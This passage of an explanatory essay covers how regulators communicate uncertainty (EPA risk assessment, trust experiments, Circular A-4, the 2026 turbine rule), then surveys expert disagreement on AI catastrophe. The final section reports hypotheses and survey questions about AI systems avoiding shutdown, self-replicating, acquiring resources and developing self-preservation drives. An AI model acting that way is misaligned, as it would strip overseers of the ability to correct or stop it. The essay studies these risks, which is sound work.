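The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change tried to solve this by publishing a table of definitions. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" at least 90 percent. In a series of studies, David Budescu and colleagues tested how readers understood these terms. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, readers' interpretations often didn't match the panel's definitions. People gave figures too low for the high-probability terms and too high for the low-probability ones, and some ranked the terms in a different order. Showing them the table helped only slightly. Budescu's group recommended printing the number beside the word each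 time, and describing the event precisely enough that readers know what the probability refers to.

Organizations also define probability terms differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several official scales. An event with a 97 percent probability is "very likely" for the climate panel, "extremely likely" for the European food authority and "highly likely" for NATO.

Specialists who use a word every day may not agree on what it means either. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), 19 professional forecasters in Scotland estimated how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if triggering was "likely". Ten of them said 50 or fewer, and one said 8. Forecast users' answers ranged from under 10 percent to 100 percent. The researchers suggested that forecasters may regard even a 10 percent chance of an avalanche as high.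 The meaning of probability words could shift in a similar way for any severe harm, which would make them least reliable where a misunderstanding would do the most damage.

Experts sometimes object that giving a number for their uncertainty implies more precision than they have. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff replied, in *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology, that officials have to guess how strong the evidence is if they aren't told. An expert who finds a single probability too precise can still give a range.

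### Ranges and trust

Officials may worry that a range will make the public trust them less. This was the subject of five experiments by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a sentence explaining that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated their trust on a seven-point scale:

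| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two rows were small enough to be due to chance. The sentence clearly reduced trust, perhaps because readers couldn't tell how large the uncertainty was.

Three more experiments brought the total to 4,249 people. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled the results, stating the uncertainty as a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and stating it in a sentence lowered trust by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. This was also true for immigration, where people had strong prior views. Adding the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but it didn't make readers think the number was uncertain either.

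The team also ran a test on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers saw an article on a rise in unemployment to 3.9 percent, and some versions added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 who answered questions, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. These readers had volunteered and already trusted the statisticians, so they may not represent people suspicious of an agency. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with 10,519 people and figures on COVID-19.

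In the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, however, halving or doubling the width of the range barely changed how uncertain readers thought the number was. Readers noticed the range but apparently not its width. A range may therefore be safe to publish but still fail to correct false precision, unless the agency explains what the width means for the decision.

These experiments mostly used official statistics about the present, which are less alarming than a cancer risk. Studies of health risks had more mixed results. *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment* (Johnson and Slovic, 1994) reports four studies funded by the EPA. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019), most people in the pair's early research thought an agency that discussed a range was being honest. In a follow-up, people were evenly split on its honesty,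 and about a third thought the range made the government look less competent. Across several studies, 25 to 49 percent of people saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8 to 20 percent saw it as a sign of the opposite.

### Graphs and frequencies

The form of a number also affects whether readers can use it. The Institute of Medicine described 24 doctors who were asked how far they could rely on a positive result from a cancer screening test. Only one got the right answer when the information came as percentages, but 16 did when it came as counts, such as 30 out of 10,000 people.

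In a 1987 experiment, Harald Ibrekk and Granger Morgan showed 49 well-educated people nine kinds of graph of an uncertain quantity, including pie charts, error bars and probability curves. They asked each person for the average and for the chance that the value would fall in a certain interval. People did best when the answer was marked on the graph. When a probability curve had no marked average, people tended to pick the peak, which can be a large error for a skewed risk. In the comparison of two risks above, each curve peaks at 3 but has an average of 18. People who knew some statistics did no better than the rest, so an agency can't assume its own officials will read a graph correctly.

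Alan Krupnick and colleagues (2006) tried seven ways of displaying uncertainty on seven former senior EPA officials, who had to decide whether to tighten the Clean Air Interstate Rule. The officials found tables easy to use and valued a chart of how much each source of uncertainty contributed to the total. Most said cumulative curves, which show the chance of being below each value, didn't help. Almost all said the ordinary probability curve inclined them toward the middle option, so a display can influence the choice. Their final choices covered all three options, including doing nothing. Seven people are too few to show which display leads to better decisions.

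### Openness and delay

A company that wants to avoid a rule can cite the agency's own uncertainties as a reason to wait. The Institute of Medicine committee acknowledged that uncertainty analyses and concerns about uncertainty had delayed some rules, including one on dioxin. When the EPA limited mercury from power plants in 2011, its administrator said the rule had taken 20 years. The Regulatory Review's *Making Decisions without All the Answers* attributes much of that time to continuing uncertainty about the health threat. Fischhoff warned, in an article available from the National Academies (2012), that officials may also stall, showing "exaggerated hesitancy" to avoid responsibility.

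The 2013 committee argued that if every decision document discussed unresolved uncertainties, readers might come to see them as normal, and opponents would find it harder to present them as a scandal. It said this "could mitigate" attempts at delay, but cited no case in which it had. According to the 2009 National Academies committee, risk assessors strongly believed that admitting uncertainty makes an agency more credible, but the committee knew of no research that proved it. The Institute of Medicine found limited evidence that openness increases trust, and somewhat better evidence that secrecy reduces it.

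The later experiments support part of the committees' case, because they suggest that an agency loses little public trust by reporting a numerical range. But they don't address delay, which depends less on ordinary readers than on companies, courts and politicians. A company's lawyers can use a number's range in a lawsuit even if they trust the number. They can also look for uncertainties that the agency left out, which may do more damage because the agency has no answer ready.

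How well openness about uncertainty works probably depends on what the agency can show about the decision. For the Clean Air Interstate Rule, it could show that the benefits exceeded the costs even at the low end of the range, which leaves little reason to wait for a better estimate. If the range had extended both above and below the costs, opponents would have had a fair argument for more research, and the agency would have had to compare the value of that research with the harm done in the meantime. A bare list of uncertainties doesn't show whether the decision holds across the range or whether more research is worth the wait, and it is the form of openness most likely to invite delay.

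An agency can also cite false precision as a reason to drop a figure, as the EPA recently did. The 2009 committee's advice instead supports reporting the figure with fewer digits and a wider range.

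## What the EPA and the White House did with the advice

The EPA adopted the committees' advice on planning an assessment more readily than their advice on estimating risk. For decades, it also reported ranges for the dollar value of health benefits in its air-pollution rules. In January 2026, it stopped putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone.

### The 2014 framework

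In 2010 about 120 EPA risk assessors and decision makers met to discuss the 2009 report and two other Academy reports. The discussions led to EPA's *Framework for Human Health Risk Assessment to Inform Decision Making* (2014). The agency told assessors to plan each assessment around the coming decision and to identify the options early, as the 2009 committee had recommended. It wanted every assessment to be "fit for purpose", and told assessors to keep asking whether the assessment informs the choice among options and whether it would have to change to distinguish between those options.

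The EPA kept the Red Book's separation between estimating a risk and choosing what to do about it. It called public input essential, but in its list of general principles it said only that assessors should consider public involvement. That is much weaker than the repeated rounds of analysis and discussion that the 1996 committee wanted.

The framework compiles existing EPA guidance without replacing any of it. The agency acknowledged that staff would need training before the ideas became normal practice. In EPA's *Expert Panel Comments*, one reviewer, M. Callahan, called the draft "a disappointment, not for what it contains but for what is missing". Callahan pointed out that earlier EPA frameworks had introduced new ideas, such as problem formulation in ecological risk assessments.

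### Defaults, elicitation and costs

The EPA made less progress on defaults. The 1994 and 2009 committees both asked it to state what evidence would justify replacing one, but in 2012 Rodricks and Levy reported that no generally usable criteria had appeared. They described a deadlock in which regulators hesitate to rely on new research, especially if it suggests a lower risk than the default does. According to The Regulatory Review, Congress's auditors had found in 2006 that the agency usually relied on its defaults. The 2009 committee proposed departing from a default only when the evidence for the alternative is "clearly superior", but assessors would still need a way to judge that.

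The EPA used expert elicitation more than the 2009 committee had expected, though mainly for air pollution. It included the 12 experts' answers on fine particles in dozens of regulatory analyses, according to Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. Its software for estimating health benefits routinely produced percentiles as well as single figures. The agency published white papers on elicitation in 2011 and on probabilistic methods in 2014, but did not require its programs to use either.

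The EPA gave less attention to uncertainty about costs. The 2013 National Academies committee was impressed by the agency's work on health risks, but asked it to fund research on how accurate its past predictions of costs, benefits and technology had been. The committee suggested that outside analysts might be less biased than EPA staff. It also found no specific guidance on uncertainty about social factors, such as how fairly a rule treats different communities, and told senior managers to check whether the agency had enough expertise in economics, decision analysis and communication.

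### Too much analysis or too little

Bernard Goldstein, a former head of the EPA's research office, criticized excessive analysis in a 2011 article subtitled "If it ain't broke…". Adam Finkel, who served on the 2009 committee, disagreed and thought the EPA still understated both uncertainty and variability. One of his main complaints was that the agency estimated cancer risks as if all adults were equally susceptible.

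Both criticisms can be right, because the value of better analysis depends on the decision. Suppose the EPA estimates that a rule would prevent one cancer, which it values at $10 million. If that estimate is correct for a person of median sensitivity, and people differ as much as the 2009 committee suggested, the rule would prevent about 6.8 cancers, worth $68 million. If the rule costs $5 million, it is worthwhile on either estimate, and Goldstein would be right that the extra analysis adds nothing. But if it costs $30 million, the EPA would wrongly reject it by ignoring the differences that concern Finkel.

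In this example, the straight-line default may overstate the risk to the median person, perhaps by more than a factor of 6.8, so the two errors could cancel out. Nobody can tell whether they do without studying both. Goldstein's objection is strongest when a decision is already clear, while Finkel's is strongest when costs and benefits are close.

### What Circular A-4 requires

Presidents since Ronald Reagan have told agencies to compare the benefits and costs of their major rules. The White House Office of Management and Budget explains how in Circular A-4. The 2003 version requires agencies to report estimates of both benefits and costs that "reflect the full probability distribution of potential consequences", and where possible to give upper and lower bounds along with a central estimate. It also calls for a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for rules with effects of $1 billion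 a year or more. This extra step for larger rules is a simple form of tiering. The office issued a new version in 2023, but rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 one, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

### The 2025 order on "gold standard" science

In May 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order on how federal agencies use science. Some of its requirements closely match the committees' advice. Agency employees must document uncertainties, including how those uncertainties carry through a model, and must communicate how uncertain their findings are. The EPA's analysis of the Clean Air Interstate Rule treated emissions as exactly known, which an analyst who followed these requirements could not do.

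The order also directs agencies to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" only where the law requires it or where these are "otherwise pertinent" to the action. In one of the order's examples, the National Marine Fisheries Service relied on a worst-case projection of the North Atlantic right whale population that it thought was "very likely" wrong, and a federal appeals court overturned its opinion. The order also criticizes agencies for using a climate scenario that assumes the world will burn more coal than it can probably recover.

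The order doesn't define "highly unlikely" or "overly precautionary", so its effect depends greatly on who applies it. An opponent of a chemical rule could call the EPA's straight-line default overly precautionary because it gives an upper bound on the risk. Leaving out unlikely possibilities can also hide most of a severe risk, as in Freudenburg's calculation. The order separately requires openness about how likely each scenario is, which fits the committees' advice better because officials can then give an unlikely scenario the weight it deserves.

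Each agency head must also put a senior appointee, possibly a political one, in charge of investigating alleged violations. The person who judges whether an assessment is too cautious may therefore work for an official who dislikes its conclusion, so this is not the independent review that the 2009 committee wanted.

Critics attacked the order's motives as well as its text. *Trump's Executive Order Puts Science Under the Thumb of Politics* (Barbati-Dajches, 2025) called it a smoke screen for a political agenda. In *Executive Order 'Restoring Gold Standard Science'*, FABBS (2025), a federation of scientific societies, disputed the order's account of falling trust in scientists, noting that trust was lower than before the pandemic but had recently risen. The newsletter article *When Certainty Becomes a Weapon* warned that agencies could use the order to set aside inconvenient science as too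 uncertain. The order does not direct agencies to discard an estimate because it is uncertain, but eight months later the EPA discarded one for that reason.

### The end of dollar values for fine particles and ozone

The EPA made the change in a rule on new combustion turbines, which burn fuel to generate power for electric utilities, factories and data centers. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form both fine particles and ozone. When the agency proposed tighter limits in 2024, it estimated health benefits of up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The final rule was weaker than the proposal, and the agency put no dollar value on its health effects.

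In its analysis of the final rule, the EPA (2026) argued that its past practice had given the public "a false sense of precision". It objected to publishing single figures for uncertain benefits. It also objected to estimating them with a *benefit-per-ton* value, a national average that analysts multiply by the tons of pollution a rule prevents. This average doesn't account for where the pollution is released, although a ton released upwind of a city harms more people than a ton released in a remote area. The agency argued that the benefits become more uncertain as the air gets cleaner, and questioned whether to count them where the air already meets national standards.

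These are the agency's main figures for the final rule, compared with keeping the old limits:

| Effect of the final rule, 2025–2032 | EPA estimate |
|---|---|
| Costs for turbines with stricter limits | $19.4 million |
| Net savings for efficient turbines with looser limits | $53.2 million to $106 million |
| Total change in nitrogen oxide emissions | From 765 tons less to 220 tons more |
| Value of the effects on health | None given |

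The dollar figures use a 3 percent discount rate, and the emissions row is the sum of the agency's yearly figures. The ranges come from an assumption that companies will build between two and four of the efficient turbines every five years. Emissions fall over the period if they build two and rise if they build four, so the EPA's figures don't show whether the rule makes the air cleaner or dirtier.

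### The critics' case

The agency was right that some of its earlier estimates looked too certain, including its range for the Clean Air Interstate Rule. Susan Dudley, who directs a center for regulatory studies at George Washington University, shares some of the EPA's concerns. In The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles*, she argues that the agency tends to exaggerate these benefits by making cautious assumptions at several steps. She finds it hard to believe that reducing one pollutant provides half the benefits of all federal regulations. But she wants the EPA to publish most-likely estimates and reasonable ranges, and she objects to leaving the benefits out.

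Dudley also criticizes the EPA for giving every prevented death the same value, even though many of the people who die from fine particles are old. The agency has recently used $12 million per death. If it instead valued each year of life at $500,000, preventing a death that would have come five years early would be worth $2.5 million. Jana Milford, a scientist who has served on the EPA's Science Advisory Board, replies in *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* (Issues in Science and Technology) that researchers have yet to work out how the value of an extra year varies with age. The EPA could publish estimates using both methods to show officials how much the result depends on this choice.

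Resources for the Future, a research institute whose economists work on such estimates, disputes the claim that the EPA hid the uncertainty. The agency had reported confidence ranges for decades, and its 2024 guidelines recommended giving a central estimate with a range. Its 2024 turbine proposal gave separate results from two studies, one of 1.6 million adults and the other of 68.5 million Medicare enrollees. Milford adds that the EPA used benefit-per-ton values mainly for rules with small effects on emissions, and ran full air-quality models for those with larger effects. The imprecision of benefit-per-ton values is therefore a poor reason to stop valuing benefits in every rule.

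The EPA's argument about air that already meets the standards is even weaker. When it tightened the fine-particle standard to 9 micrograms per cubic meter in 2024, the agency wrote that studies continued to support a straight-line relationship between exposure and deaths, with no threshold. It acknowledged more uncertainty below 8 micrograms. However, the standard is a policy judgment about how much protection is enough, and does not mark the point where harm stops. Analysts can show officials how much of the benefit occurs below the standard, as they did in earlier rules.

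### How the decision compares with the three reports

None of the three reports supports leaving out an estimate because it is uncertain. The 2009 committee asked for even treatment of uncertainty, but in the turbine analysis the EPA published costs to three significant figures and left out benefits. The costs were uncertain too, though the section on that uncertainty is one short paragraph. The agency had no data on the cost of better combustion controls for smaller turbines, so it used the cost of a different technology and said this probably made the total too high. It also warned that the turbines in its data might not represent future ones.

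The 1996 committee distrusted decisions based on a single dollar figure, but it wanted officials to consider more kinds of harm. The EPA instead left out both the dollar value of the health effects and the number of deaths and illnesses, which it could have estimated without putting a price on them. A spokesperson told Axios, in *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering" the effect on health. ABC News (2026) reported that Lee Zeldin, the agency's administrator, wrote that it would still consider lives saved when setting limits. That may be true, but readers of the analysis can't tell how much weight the agency gave those lives.

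The 2013 committee's test was whether better information could change the decision. The EPA's figures allow a rough answer for the looser limit on efficient turbines. At the lower rate of construction, each year's new turbines add 47 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. If those built from 2027 to 2032 run for 30 years, as the agency assumed when it estimated their fuel savings, they add about 8,500 tons in total. Discounted at 3 percent, as the savings were, that is equivalent to about 4,700 tons today. The $53.2 million in savings is therefore about $11,000 per ton. At the higher rate of construction, the savings and the tons both double, so the ratio stays the same.

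If a ton of nitrogen oxides does more than $11,000 worth of harm, the looser limit costs the public more than it saves turbine owners. Officials therefore needed only good reason to think the harm was above or below $11,000, not a precise value.

### Later rules and the research office

The turbine rule is small, but the change could affect much larger rules. According to the Cato Institute's *Should PM2.5 Regulation Be Decentralized?*, EPA rules provided at least 71 percent of the benefits that agencies valued in dollars for major federal regulations from 2006 to 2016, and air-quality rules accounted for about 95 percent of the EPA's share. Milford reports that the EPA has also declined to estimate the health effects of weaker rules on waste incinerators and on plants that sterilize products with ethylene oxide, a carcinogen. In the 2026 essay series *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits*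 (Cecot, Coglianese and Dudley), Caroline Cecot argued that the administration was giving too little weight to human health, and Cary Coglianese argued that federal regulatory analysis was moving backwards.

Outside researchers have made some of the missing estimates. In September 2026 the EPA repealed its limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. Those limits had also reduced other pollution, and Neal Fann, Daniel Mork and Bryan Hubbell estimated in Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* that the lost health benefits were worth more than double the EPA's estimate of the savings. Even if they were worth exactly double, the expected loss would exceed the savings as long as the chance that the pollution causes the predicted harm was above 50 percent. Only one of the EPA's 12 experts on fine particles put the chance of a causal link below 50 percent. An independent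 check would be useful, because the estimate depends on a model of the future power supply and Hubbell is also one of the institute's critics of the turbine analysis.

The EPA said it would resume valuing these benefits once its models meet "rigorous" standards, and promised to seek peer review of any new methods. But in July 2025 it had announced it would eliminate its Office of Research and Development and create an Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions. The research office included the center that requested the 2009 report, and one of the office's scientists co-chaired the panel that wrote the 2014 framework.

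## How far experts disagree about AI catastrophe, and why

The 12 experts on fine particles gave median estimates that differed by a little more than a factor of two. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe differ far more. Among computer scientists, Yann LeCun puts the chance at effectively zero and Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). People in the field call such an estimate a "p(doom)", but some use "doom" to mean that every human dies, while others include the collapse of civilization, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

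### Early estimates and how they turned out

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Some were specialists in those threats. Others were *superforecasters*, generalists with an outstanding record of predicting world events, mostly over a year or two. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much.

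The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have known answers. Both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which specialists had given an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across that result and three benchmark tests, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent. Both groups had also expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had by 2024, so they weren't generally reluctant to predict change.

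So far, track records can't show whether the specialists' higher estimates of catastrophe risk deserve more trust than the other group's lower ones. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. Participants who did better on the short-run questions were neither more nor less worried about the long run.

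In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered this version gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, with the middle 90 percent of answers between 0 and 70 percent. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. An official who quotes only one of these averages is taking a side in the dispute over how to average the answers.

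### The newest estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years. They gave separate estimates for two scenarios for 2030: slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

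The panel thought smaller harms were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent, so superforecasters aren't less worried than experts about AI in general.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the *Delphi method*, in which people answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. They asked about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if nobody took additional precautions. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5 percent.

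These figures use a lower threshold for catastrophe than the others, which helps explain why they look alarming in comparison. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that these thresholds might not be equivalent. At the $10 million per death used for the invented town, a million deaths would be valued at $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold.

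Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question and averaged 50.5 percent before the event. People who choose to attend an event on the subject are probably more worried than most.

| Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Who answered | Estimate |
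|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Experts on the standing panel | 62% (median) |
| A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Delphi panel | 21.5% (mean) |
| More than 10 percent of people die within five years | 2100 | Experts on the standing panel | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid (medians) |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
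| Nearly the same | None | Harvard audience | 50.5% (mean) |

Kauk also put the 2023 question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. This agreement is weak evidence that the true figure is near 10 percent. The models probably learned from many of the same texts, including published expert surveys, much as the fine-particle experts all relied on the same core studies. An agency that consulted ten models instead of ten people could see a consensus that doesn't exist among human experts.

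### Eight weeks of argument

If experts disagree because they have never properly heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should bring them closer. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tested this with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. They recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, all AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well.

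Everyone forecast how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below 1 million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent in which the two had to summarize each other's views.

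| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median forecast fell from 250 times the skeptics' to about 170 times, but the arguments did not cause all of that change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because policymakers had begun to respond to AI risk. At the end, the highest individual forecast was still 550,000 times the lowest.

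Each group could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. The result is good evidence that well-informed people can still disagree widely after weeks of discussion, but it doesn't show how divided the field is as a whole, because the organizers chose these 22 people for their strong disagreement.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might explain the gap. They and the organizers suggested about 250 and made quick forecasts on 33 of them. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and how it would change their estimate of catastrophe. The organizers then calculated a kind of value of information that measures how far an answer would move people's beliefs rather than how much it would improve a decision.

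The question most likely to reduce disagreement was about METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the real world. For one typical pair of opponents, the effects would be:

| | Skeptic's estimate | Concerned participant's estimate |
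|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The gap between these two would widen if the answer were "yes" and narrow if it were "no". They thought "no" more likely, so the answer should narrow the gap by about one percentage point on average, which is only 5 percent of it.

Other skeptics would react more strongly. The median skeptic would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent after a "yes", but thought that answer had only a 1 percent chance. Someone at 0.1 percent can't consistently give more than a 10 percent chance to learning something that would raise their estimate to 1 percent, because their estimate today would then already have to be above 0.1 percent.

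Several popular topics would not change the median participant's estimate in either group, including whether AI speeds up US economic growth by 2030 and whether the government requires tests before release. Among the questions due by 2030, each group would learn most from whether people like themselves changed their minds. The skeptics would look to superforecasters, and the concerned group to alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That may be a sensible way to use other people's knowledge, but it doesn't show an agency what to measure.

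### Definitions, parameters and causal models

The committees' terms help separate several disagreements that a single p(doom) combines. Some of the spread in published figures comes from different definitions and dates, as the first table shows. These differences can't explain the gap in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, where skeptics and a concerned group answered the same question. The median probability that more than 60 percent of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100 was 1 percent among skeptics and 32 percent among the concerned group. The groups were closer on a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low human well-being, with medians of 30 and 40 percent. Many skeptics therefore see a substantial chance of serious harm from AI but think it would probably come later and stop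 short of extinction.

Parameter uncertainty covers quantities such as how fast AI will improve. Both groups saw about a 90 percent chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically important mental work by 2100. Yet the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Speed clearly affects the risk, since the 2026 panel's estimate for 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow. But the two groups' risk estimates differed by a factor of 170, so speed before 2030 probably explains only a modest part of the gap.

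Moderate disagreements about several parameters can compound into a huge one. Skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Suppose there are five such steps, each possible only if the previous ones have happened. Someone who gives each step a 25 percent chance puts the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent, while someone who gives each a 72 percent chance puts it at 19 percent. Neither holds an extreme view about any single step, but their estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of about 200.

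The concerned group argued that survival requires many things to go right. If humanity needs five independent safeguards to hold, someone who is 95 percent confident in each should expect a 23 percent chance that at least one fails. The two sides disagree about the structure of the problem, so a better estimate of one step won't settle the dispute. This is model uncertainty, like the choice between curves that fit the same mouse data.

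The central causal question is whether training produces AI systems that seek control. Many safety researchers think it may, because of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, since both help it reach that goal. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views fell into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Overall, 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, and 37 percent agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own.

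Only 21 percent of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried experts tended to know least about such concepts. Field concluded that explaining them better would help. But people who already doubt the danger may also be less inclined to read about it, and the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration barely changed their views after 80 hours of reading and debate.

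The survey also suggests that safety researchers and academics may disagree more about whether people could stop a dangerous AI system than about whether one will arise. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 3.7 and academics 3.4 on whether drives for self-preservation would emerge. On whether people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9. This result is rough because only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, and only a tenth of the people invited took part.

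These causal models rest on different ideas of which precedents are relevant. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of many large mammals. Experiments can show whether present AI systems resist shutdown, but not which precedent fits much more capable systems. Since the two groups agree on neither the model nor the probabilities, this is deep uncertainty as the RAND researchers defined it.

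### One risk for everyone

If one expert puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1 percent and another at 20 percent, they disagree about how likely a single outcome is, and that outcome is shared by everybody. The difference between their estimates is not variability in the committees' sense, which would mean that some people face a 1 percent risk and others a 20 percent risk.

In the invented town, officials could protect the most sensitive residents with bottled water. Human extinction would affect everyone, so protecting a particular group would not be an option. Research on whether the danger is real is therefore worth more than research on who is most exposed to it.

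Variability matters again for harms smaller than extinction. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of the world's people, it would matter which people and where they lived. Saeri and colleagues' panel considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. An agency that combined such harms with extinction in one estimate would lose the information it needs to protect those groups.

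### Whether the numbers can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. The best evidence for their view comes from the 2022 tournament, where forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions was unrelated to their beliefs about long-run risk. Most research on forecasting skill covers predictions of up to two years, and forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet.

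The answers can also depend heavily on wording. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date in the 2023 survey moved by more than 69 years when the question was when AI could automate all labor instead of when it could do most professions as well as a typical human. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made a similar complaint about how the survey asked about extinction. The survey's organizers replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they had asked about such outcomes in four ways, and that the median was 5 percent for three and 10 percent for the fourth. The risk estimates were therefore much less sensitive to wording than the dates. But a stable median shows only that researchers answer similar questions in similar ways, and they could all be wrong.

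Sometimes a published figure isn't a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute had to reword a result of 23 percent for rapid AI progress by 2030 in *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Critics had pointed out that the experts were predicting what share of the panel would later say progress had been rapid, not how likely rapid progress was.

Forecasts of capabilities are easier to defend because people can check them sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecasts for several benchmarks in 2025 were mostly close to the results. Three-quarters of those forecasters put the chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes above 10 percent. Their record is a reason to take their views on the speed of AI progress seriously, but it provides little evidence about what happens after human-level AI arrives.

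The case for using the numbers is the Bayesian one, that officials can't avoid judging the risk. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Suspending access implies some view of how dangerous the models are, and so would leaving them available. If officials don't state that view, nobody can criticize it or check whether they apply it consistently. Describing the risk in words instead of numbers is no safer, because even specialists disagree widely about what "likely" means.

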